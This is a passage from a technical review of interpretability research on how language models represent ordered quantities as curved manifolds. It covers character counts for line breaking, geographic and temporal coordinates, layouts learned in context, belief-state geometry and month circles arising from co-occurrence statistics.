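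Whatever the width of the line, the head attends most strongly to the newline when $k-i=\varepsilon$, that is, when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. As in the Clock method of addition, attention multiplies coordinates together, which a weighted sum can't do.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this and called them boundary heads. They trained a separate probe for each count and each width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the width of equal size, but the cosine reached only about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's query and key matrices, each count best matched a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. This is strong evidence for a geometric operation, because it comes from the head's weights and holds across the range of widths,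 not just on a few chosen prompts.

Ringing creates some false matches with distant widths, but these receive little attention because the softmax exaggerates the differences between scores when it turns them into attention weights.

A single boundary head leaves ambiguities. The output of one head was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most over other distances:

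| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the three outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that spaces the distances evenly. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

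### Why not a straight line?

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why storing the count as a single number, larger for longer lines, wouldn't work well, even though it would be simpler.

The need to compare the character count $i$ with the line width $k$ is one reason not to store each as a single number, but it is a weaker reason than it looks, because a constant stored next to each number would make the comparison possible. The query $(i,-1)$ and the key $(1,k)$ have the dot product $i-k$, which reaches zero exactly at the line's limit. Without the constants, an attention score multiplies the two numbers, and the product $ik$ keeps growing as the line gets longer, with no peak or threshold at the limit.

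Their other reason, resolution, seems more convincing. To distinguish 41 from 42 despite noise, the model needs a minimum distance between neighbouring counts. On a straight line, 150 such steps would require very long vectors. Transformers also rescale activations before each sublayer, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. That leaves mostly direction, and the directions along a straight line span at most 180 degrees.

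A curve can keep all the vectors at a similar length, and its ripples separate neighbours further. On a single circle of 150 counts, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart. Adding two more circles of equal size, which the counts go around two and three times, increases this to about 5.2 degrees. More dimensions would separate neighbours further but leave less room for everything else the model has to represent.

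### Break or continue

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads feed features that respond to the distance from the limit but not to the next word. Much later in the model, other features respond to both. Some fire only if the likely next word is too long for the space left, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others fire when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

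To see what makes this decision possible, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only slightly. They therefore behave much like the two coordinates of a map, and a flat boundary separates the points where the next token fits from those where it doesn't. (This works because the question is which quantity is larger. A test of whether two quantities are equal would need something nonlinear.)

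On real text, this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranks the two correctly 91% of the time. The remaining errors come partly from the simple three-dimensional classifier and partly from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The researchers labelled each position with the token that came next, which may not be the one the model expected, and they didn't work out how the model handles words of several tokens. They also didn't intervene on this boundary, so the evidence for the final step is weaker than for the earlier ones.

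They ruled out one alternative, that the model takes the probability of every word that is too long and gives it to the newline. Removing the newlines from the text should then leave the relative probabilities of the words that fit much the same, but the distributions with and without newlines were quite different.

### How the early heads build the curve

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Their outputs affect it about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

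The vector for each token already contains the token's length, represented on a small curve. The heads in layer 0 estimate the character count roughly from the number of tokens since the last newline, though a head could in principle add up the token lengths. One of these heads attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so attention on the newline is evidence for a count of around 16, and no attention on it is evidence for a much higher count. The head then corrects its estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

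Other heads switch attention away from the newline at other distances. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five heads in layer 0 are enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate, and 11 heads across both layers reach an $R^2$ of 0.97.

No single head produces the curve, so someone who examines heads one at a time could miss it. The model seems to count the characters between newlines in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads, but the researchers don't know how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one line width. It might use the longest line, or a moving average that favours recent ones.

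### Changing the count

To test the count curve, the researchers deleted its subspace from an early layer. The prediction loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they used a random subspace of the same size. The count is active on almost every token, which leaves less room than usual for unrelated features in the same directions.

They also swapped average activations on the "aluminum" prompt. At the last token, they replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for another count, and adjusted the token before it to match. They did this in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a newline. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

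A mean swap doesn't test the points between the averages, but those matter less here because a character count is a whole number and each count has its own average. Neither test shows that the shape of the curve matters, because the ten features span much the same subspace as the curve. The case for the shape therefore depends on the boundary heads' weights.

In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues looked for inputs that would mislead the counting heads. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which list changes to source code, they attend to the characters "@@" instead. It can make sense to start counting from "@@" in a diff. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly.

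They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from 0.79, but a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The effect also appeared when they asked the model which of two texts was shorter, and its answers were consistent with counting from the "@@".

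Predicting a new failure from a mechanism is a good test of whether someone understands it. This prediction confirms which heads count characters and where they start counting. It isn't evidence for the curve in particular, because a model that passed the count along as ten separate features could make the same mistake.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the ten features completely specify the count, and so does a position on the curve. The boundary head's operation can be described as a table of interaction strengths between count features and width features or, in terms of the curve, as a rotation.

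They needed the features to find the mechanism. They first tried using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They were fitting probes to the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and hadn't expected the width to appear only at newlines. They learned from the attribution graph which quantities to look for, and where. They then began to suspect a curve because pairs of count features were active together.

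The features were also hard to interpret. In a quick look at examples, dozens seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after measuring their responses on artificial text. One family tracks how far short of the limit the previous line stopped. If a line broke eight characters early, the next word must have been too long for that space, which helps the model predict that word.

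A description that stops at the features is true but needlessly complicated, which the researchers call a complexity tax. If there are about as many width features as count features, the feature description needs roughly 100 interaction strengths for each boundary head. The geometric description needs two curves and an offset, and it explains why those 100 strengths form a diagonal band.

That saving depended on already knowing the variable. Characters are easy to count, so the researchers could average the activations for each character count and plot the result. They used only features for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum". They describe their work as an existence proof, not a general recipe, and call for methods that find such structures automatically.

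### Partial reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted 12–20% of the newlines. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, and Gemma 2 models predicted 71–78%. The paper suggests that the training text may matter more than size.

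In most of the stronger models, the counts lie in the right order along a curve, but the curve differs from Haiku's. Linear probes for the count worked best at layers 3 to 18, with a top $R^2$ of 0.87. Three principal components explained 94–98% of the variance in these models. On Gurnee and colleagues' account, a curve with fewer dimensions should separate neighbouring counts less well. These models may therefore count less precisely than Haiku, though the data and line widths also differed.

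T-Tech also fitted a period to each curve and got about 155 characters for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. This similarity probably reflects the method more than the models, because the principal components of almost any smoothly changing curve come out as waves that fit the sampled range, which here was 150 characters.

T-Tech studied public SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 but made no interventions. The 20 features that varied most with position peaked at points across nearly the whole line, as in Haiku, though their automatic labels often left out this role. The atoms of these features also spanned nearly the same curve as the original activations. This result is weaker than Gurnee and colleagues' reconstruction because it ignores how strongly each feature fires.

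*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that deleting the three leading components of the count curve at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B raised the average line-breaking error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting random directions had no effect. But deleting the three directions of an idealised helix fitted with probes barely changed the error at widths up to 150. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts up to 300, because the curve did not make a second turn. Line breaking therefore depends on the subspace spanned by the leading components, but a helix only roughly describes what is in it.

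The researchers then trained a small addition to the model's weights to pull its activations towards the ideal helix, with no feedback on its output. The table gives the average error over widths up to 300.

| Version of the model | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Trained towards an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Trained so that a linear probe reads the right count | 7.9 |
| Trained towards a helix in random directions | 10.6 |
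| Trained on the output in the usual way | 4.6 |
| Original, with the helix coordinates of a trained model inserted | 12.9 |

Training the representation clearly improves line breaking. But a linear target does nearly as well as the helix, and inserting the cleaned-up helix coordinates into the original model barely helps. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a more accurate count and changes elsewhere in the activations, with little from the helical shape.

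Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a much smaller transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The count curve appeared fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model began to break lines accurately. Deleting the curve's subspace had no effect before this transition, but afterwards it did increasing damage as the curve approached its final form.

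### Counting down to other limits

The comparison between two curves also appears in a larger open model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of a given number of words that end in a given word. They found three attention heads in layer 18 that read the target length, each responding most at a different distance from the end. All three use the same key matrix, so they can differ only in how they transform the current position.

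The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of 20 characters, the model predicts a third of about the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took the activations at the marks that close the strings in one prompt, where strings had 10 to 24 characters, and inserted them into a prompt with strings of 30 to 50. The model then ended its next string at close to the shorter length. The activations at these marks therefore encode the target length, much as those at newlines encode the line width in Haiku.

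In these heads, target lengths and current positions lie on two aligned curves, so that each position matches the target of the same length. The evidence for this alignment consists of similarities and plots, because the interventions replaced whole activations and didn't isolate the curve. Lengths in words, in characters and in DNA sequences also had closely related representations, up to a conversion factor. In ordinary text, the researchers found the heads active in tables drawn with text characters and in tweets quoted by news articles. The mechanism appears across tasks and in models from two companies, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

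### Brackets, indentation, tables and number size

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues had already found rippled curves for the row and column numbers of tables in Haiku. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines tables and three other quantities, including a number's order of magnitude, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Its "twist score" measures how much an attention head's query matrix changes the relative distances between values.

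| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe score in each model | Highest twist score (Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 |
| Table column | 1 | 98–99.6% | not reported |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Number size | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 |

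Bassi and Tomar propose that a model represents a quantity as a clean one-dimensional curve if it can read the quantity more or less directly from the current token, as they think it can for brackets. Quantities that depend on information from many positions would need more dimensions, and the model's attention heads would have to construct them.

The bracket results probably don't replicate the character-count result. If one component accounts for over 90% of the variance, the depth averages lie close to a straight line, whereas the count curve needed six components. In Gemma 2 2B, the line mostly separates depth 0 from the other depths, because the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. The bracket probes scored above 99% on their training data but only 53–57% on new data.

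The twist score also doesn't measure what boundary heads do. A head that slides a curve along itself leaves all the distances on it unchanged, so it would score zero. The high scores in Qwen show that its heads distort the arrangement of values more than Gemma's do. The most strongly twisting heads kept the values roughly in order for indentation but not for number size.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the components along each representation's three main directions between tokens with different values. Probe accuracy fell by 26 to 83 percentage points on the four tasks scored by accuracy. Swapping along random directions lowered it by at most about 1 point. The larger drop was almost guaranteed, because the swap replaces the components along the directions in which the values differ most. They acknowledge that the test shows where the information is but not whether the model's output depends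 on it.

In Gemma 2 2B, 15 of the 20 SAE features that varied most with bracket depth responded mainly to particular depths, and a few rose or fell steadily. For number size, 12 of the top 20 responded mainly to particular sizes, but none rose or fell steadily and their responses followed no clear order. A researcher could label each of those 12 features and still have no sign that the values form a sequence. But the averages didn't show a clear sequence either, so the dictionary may not be the reason it is missing.

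## Maps, timelines and degrees of belief

Some ordered quantities don't need a curve as elaborate as the one for character counts. A linear probe can read the locations of places and the dates of events directly from a language model's activations, which makes them an easy case for a sparse dictionary. The layouts that a model builds from its prompt are harder, as are its estimates of uncertain quantities.

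### Latitude and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places. Other probes predicted when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, or when a headline appeared.

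The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. For each entity, "error" is the proportion of other entities whose predictions landed closer to its true place or date than its own prediction did, so guessing would give 0.5. In the last column, the probe was tested on names from a country, state, borough, century, decade or year that its training data left out entirely.

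| Names | $R^2$ | Error | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes raised the $R^2$ by 0.015 at most, so curvature had little left to explain.

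The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. If the model had only one feature per country, all at right angles to one another, a probe could add up those directions, each weighted by its country's latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The probe, not the model, would then contain the map. Such a probe should fail on a country missing from its training data, because it would have no weight for that country's direction. The real probes got worse but still did much better than guessing. They placed a missing country in roughly the right direction from the average of the training data, though not in the right spot, and the probes for dates hardly got worse. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real coordinate, because features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

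The evidence that the model uses these coordinates is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe directions and which respond to location or date across different kinds of names. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed one "time neuron" at a range of values while the model completed sentences ending in "was written in 19", and this changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one space neuron hurt predictions of climate types most, and switching off another mostly affected the word "Europe". Switching off time neurons mainly hurt predictions of album and song titles, so those neurons probably do more than record a date. None of these results shows that the model calculates with its map, for example to work out which of two cities is further north.

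### Why a straight coordinate survives splitting

Applied to an SAE's reconstruction, a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ gives, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

For latitude, each active feature contributes its strength times a fixed number, which measures how far "north" its atom points. As long as the reconstruction is accurate, these contributions add up to the same latitude whether the dictionary divides the world into five regions or five thousand, and the researcher doesn't need to know which features belong together. Months are harder because December and January are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 12 and 1. A probe for the month number would fail between them, so the researcher has to suspect beforehand that the months form a circle.

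A probe can still read a straight coordinate for years when a dictionary splits it into several features. Bhalla and colleagues found separate features for decade and final digit. Suppose the feature for the 1980s adds 80 to the probe's reading and the feature for a final 7 adds 7, so the probe reads 87 for 1987. Both the decade feature and the digit feature change between 1989 and 1990, so a list of active features doesn't show that the two years are adjacent, but the probe still reads 89 and 90.

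Decade and digit features can produce only certain shapes, though. Because their vectors add, the step from 1980 to 1989 must be the same vector as the step from 1930 to 1939, so the century consists of ten identical pieces. A straight line meets this condition, but an arc doesn't because its direction changes. Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on a curve in GPT-2, so a dictionary for that model would need more features or would leave some of the curve in its reconstruction error. A linear probe might not reveal the problem, just as it didn't reveal the curve of character counts.

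### Dates in a question and a car on a hill

A better way to find the shape is to compare several candidates. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models short texts about three people, each with a date, time or duration, followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". For each candidate shape, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters, they calculated how far apart any two dates should be. They then looked for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that matched those distances, and tested it on new prompts.

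In small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the best shape depended on the kind of time expression and was mostly the same across models. It also depended on the question. When Tiblias and colleagues kept the context and changed only the cue (to ask who was born in spring, for example), the arrangement of the dates changed to suit the new question. A picture of "the date circle" from one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Rival shapes often had similar scores, so the researchers used statistical tests to choose between them.

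They also found that adding noise to the activations in the fitted subspace consistently made answers worse, while equal noise in random subspaces made almost no difference. As with the similar tests on character counts, this shows that the models need the information in that subspace, but not that its shape matters.

Goodfire tested the shape more directly, in a much simpler model that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's activations for the images lie along a curve, ordered by the car's position. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled. Some straight paths crossed another part of the curve, and there the car jumped to the position corresponding to that part. The car's position is a single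 number, like latitude, so whether a quantity is an easy case depends on the model as well as the quantity.

### A map learned from the prompt

A dictionary can only contain features that were useful for the text it was trained on, but a model can arrange concepts in a structure that is new in its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over the grid, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After a long enough walk, they averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the two leading principal components. In the later layers, the plotted words formed the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot formed a ring, and "apple" and "orange", which were close together in an early layer, ended up on opposite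 sides of it. A dictionary trained earlier would not have a feature for "second row of this grid", because the grid existed only in that prompt.

Park and colleagues also tried the days of the week in a shuffled order. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order. The first two components still showed the ordinary weekday circle, and a ring in the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. Someone who plotted only the first two would have missed the ring that matched the model's behaviour.

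To test whether the layout affects predictions, they replaced the last word's coordinates along the leading components with those of another word and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

| Change to the last word | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61% | 57% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| No change | 20% | 17% |

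The coordinates clearly have an effect. But the third component added a good deal, so the two-dimensional picture leaves out something the model uses.

The picture itself needs less explanation than it seems to. Park and colleagues measured the Dirichlet energy of a layout,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It fell as the prompt grew, and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose sharply. They prove that if the words minimise this energy without all collapsing together, the leading principal components are the smoothest patterns on the graph. On a ring, these are a sine and a cosine. They suggest that the model runs something like a search for the arrangement with the lowest energy.

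A much simpler process would also produce a ring. Suppose ten words start with vectors at right angles to one another, and each word's activation is its own vector plus half of each neighbour's. The first two principal components then show a perfect ring and account for 60% of the variance. A dictionary with one atom per word could describe this without any new features, by activating "apple" strongly and its two neighbours more weakly. The dictionary would then preserve the layout, but split it across atoms. The experiments don't show whether Llama mixes vectors in this way.

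*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect trouble from context. An SAE treats each token on its own, with the same sparsity penalty or cap at every position. But in two language models, the researchers found that the number of dimensions the activations fill rises steadily along a text. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation also lies in directions that the previous 500 tokens already span. They prove that if the cap on active features is no larger than the number of dimensions at some point on a surface, an accurate SAE has to use different features for points right next to each other. Longer contexts should therefore make splitting worse. They also report that a dictionary that separates what the context predicts from what is new does capture layouts learned in the prompt.

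### Can the model use the map it has drawn?

A layout can affect the next word without being of much use for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the grids in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, another open model. When the prediction came immediately after the random walk, the models reliably named a valid next word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to continue it in their reply, they struggled, although only a few formatting tokens separated the two. The layouts were about equally clear in both cases.

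In a second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as one that maps each word to the word two rows below it. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy reached only about 40%. When the researchers wrote out every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The activations reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these layouts are largely inert outside the setting that produced them. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better at this task but were still unreliable.

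Lepori and colleagues didn't intervene on the layout, so the failures after a delay could have other causes. But their results are compatible with Park and colleagues' intervention, which changed the prediction of the next word. A grid in the activations is therefore poor evidence that a model can plan a route across it.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Another shape comes from the model's uncertainty about what is producing the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a source with a few hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

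One of their examples is a source that repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit. Its hidden state is whichever of the three comes next. A reader who has seen nothing gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or a random bit that happened to be 1, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first case is twice as likely, so the next token is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. In general, the belief $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, written as a row of probabilities, changes after token $x$ to

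$$\boldsymbol{\eta}'=\frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one given hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
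| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. After "1, 0" the belief is halfway along one side, and after "0, 1" it is at a corner. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the "0, 1" case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the "1, 0" case. The theory predicts that a good model represents such beliefs differently even when they give the same probabilities for the next token.

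Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional activations reproduced this fractal, even when they fitted the map to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs, the map's output collapsed to a point. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs accounted for distances in the transformer's representation with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This representation appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers.

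The experiments included no interventions, so the results show what the activations contain but not how the model uses it. The fractal lies in a flat triangle, so three atoms, one for each corner, can rebuild every belief exactly. As on the circle, an L1 penalty may still favour extra atoms. If the corner atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for representing complete uncertainty is 1 with those atoms, but only 0.58 with a separate atom pointing at the centre of the triangle. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for uncertainty whose label has no connection with the three possibilities.

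Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. He grouped the atoms of a public SAE by the subspaces they share and found 13 promising groups. He then tested whether position inside the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature. Position predicted them better in five of the 13 groups, on points near the corners or in the interior, and in none of the three randomly formed control groups.

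This test is a start, but it is too lenient. A position in a triangle has two independent coordinates, so it can outperform any single feature even if the group only sorts tokens into three categories, with no mixtures. A comparison with all the group's features together would be fairer. The group with the best steering score seemed to track grammatical person. Its advantage held only near the corners, not in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most. One of its three corners also had no reliable meaning.

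### A mean and a spread that don't add up

The clearest example of a curved belief in a pretrained language model comes from lists of numbers. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B comma-separated whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution in *The Shape of Beliefs*. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two nearly matched.

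The model's estimate adapts when the distribution changes. When the mean of the numbers jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000, the model's mean quickly followed. Its spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to recover. An observer who assumed a single fixed distribution would have averaged all the numbers and put the mean at only 392 after 300 of the new ones.

Sarfati and colleagues averaged the activations for different means at a spread of 100, and for different spreads at a mean of 500. Each set of averages lay along a smooth curve. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, they shifted the activations halfway along the straight line towards the average for 700. This centred the output on 500 but made it far too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. Moving the activations in a straight line to increase the mean therefore also changes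 how uncertain the model is.

They then asked whether the two curves were enough to predict the activation for any combination. If the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ each contribute a vector of their own, the average activation should be

$$\mathbf{c}(\mu,\sigma)\approx\mathbf{c}(500,100)+\mathbf{u}(\mu)+\mathbf{v}(\sigma).$$

Sarfati and colleagues took $\mathbf{u}$ from the curve of means and $\mathbf{v}$ from the curve of spreads, added them, and compared the sums with the real averages for other combinations of mean and spread. The predicted points were clearly off the true surface, though they show this only in a plot, without a numerical score. They suggest that the mean and the spread interact nonlinearly.

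Near the output, some interaction is unavoidable. For a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number $n$ is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n^2+\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n+\text{a term that does not depend on } n.$$

The model computes these scores from its final activation with a linear map, apart from a rescaling, so the activation has to supply $\mu/\sigma^2$, which depends on both the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$. Raising the mean from 500 to 700 increases this quantity by 0.02 when the spread is 100 and by 0.08 when it is 50, so no single vector for "mean 700" can produce both increases.

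The same scores are a plain sum when written in terms of $1/\sigma^2$ and $\mu/\sigma^2$, so part of the failure may come from describing the surface with the wrong parameters. If that were the whole explanation, the activations for different means at one spread would lie on a straight line, and steering along that line would not have widened the distribution, as it did.

The result doesn't refute the general idea that activations are sums. In Bhalla and colleagues' model, each concept contributes a point on its own manifold. The model still works if the mean and the spread count as one concept on a two-dimensional sheet, but not if they count as two. With ten values of each, a dictionary would need about 20 local features for separate curves but could need 100 for a sheet, each for a combination such as "around 700, with little spread".

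## Does the shape do any work? Rival explanations and tests

A network can represent the months in a circle without calculating with them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network only to compress and reproduce lists of words. This task involves no arithmetic, but the network still arranged the months in calendar order around a circle. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect only which words tend to appear together, and is not on its own evidence that the model rotates it or compares it with anything.

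### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words occurred, which gives a vector $\mathbf{f}$ of zeros and ones. Their network assigns each word $i$ a direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds up the directions of the words present, and computes a reading for each word:

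$$\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j+b_i .$$

Each reading then passes through a ReLU. The sum in the middle is interference from other words. In the pentagon of five features from *Toy Models of Superposition*, interference was a false reading that the bias had to remove, but those features occurred independently. A passage that mentions January is more likely to mention December or February than August, so a reading for January that rises when December is present will often be right. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

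Suppose a network compresses the twelve months into two dimensions as well as a linear map can. Month $j$ then adds $\tfrac16\cos(30^\circ(i-j))$ to the reading for month $i$. If January occurs alone, its reading is only 0.17. If December and February occur too, January's reading rises to 0.46 and July's falls to −0.46. March reads 0.23 even though it doesn't occur, which is the kind of error that a negative bias and a ReLU can still remove. If all twelve months occur, the contributions cancel and every reading is zero.

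Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights, also favours the circle. To keep twelve features separate and filter out the interference, the network needs twelve directions of length about 1, with a total squared length of 12, whereas the circle needs a total of 2.

The circle of months was in the data before Prieto and colleagues trained any model. A principal component analysis of the twelve month columns in the word lists produced it, and the month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions reproduced it. Seasonal words also appeared in this arrangement, with "Christmas" near December. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

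In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features that co-occurred in a cycle, the shape depended on how much the network had to compress them. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten arranged them in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Prieto and colleagues also found sensible clusters among words that their networks reconstructed badly. A word can therefore end up in a sensible cluster because of the words it co-occurs with, even if the network has stored little about the word itself.

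A language model performs a different task from this network. Prieto and colleagues also found a month circle in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list every word that had appeared so far, which is close to the original task. Their result shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce a circle, but not that it produced every circle in the earlier sections.

### A symmetry in the text

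Why a circle, and not some other shape? Karkada and colleagues (2026), whose work Wurgaft and colleagues cite on this point, trace it to a symmetry in language statistics: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If this holds exactly, a table of co-occurrences has the form $c(i-j)$, and

$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}$$

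for every whole number $k$, with the same constant $\lambda_k$ for the sine. The principal components of such a table are therefore always pairs of waves. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest pair has the largest $\lambda_k$, and plotting its sine against its cosine gives a circle in calendar order. So the order that Apollo Research found missing from a list of features follows from the text, provided that the account of superposition includes correlations between features.

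In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose that cosine similarity can encode how far apart two values are, as long as distance is measured along the manifold. On the month circle, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart in a straight line and opposite months are 2 apart, only 3.9 times as far. Measured around the circle, opposite months are six times as far apart as neighbours, as they are in the calendar. This explains how a shape can carry information about its concept, but does not show whether a later layer reads that information.

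### Features that store a value

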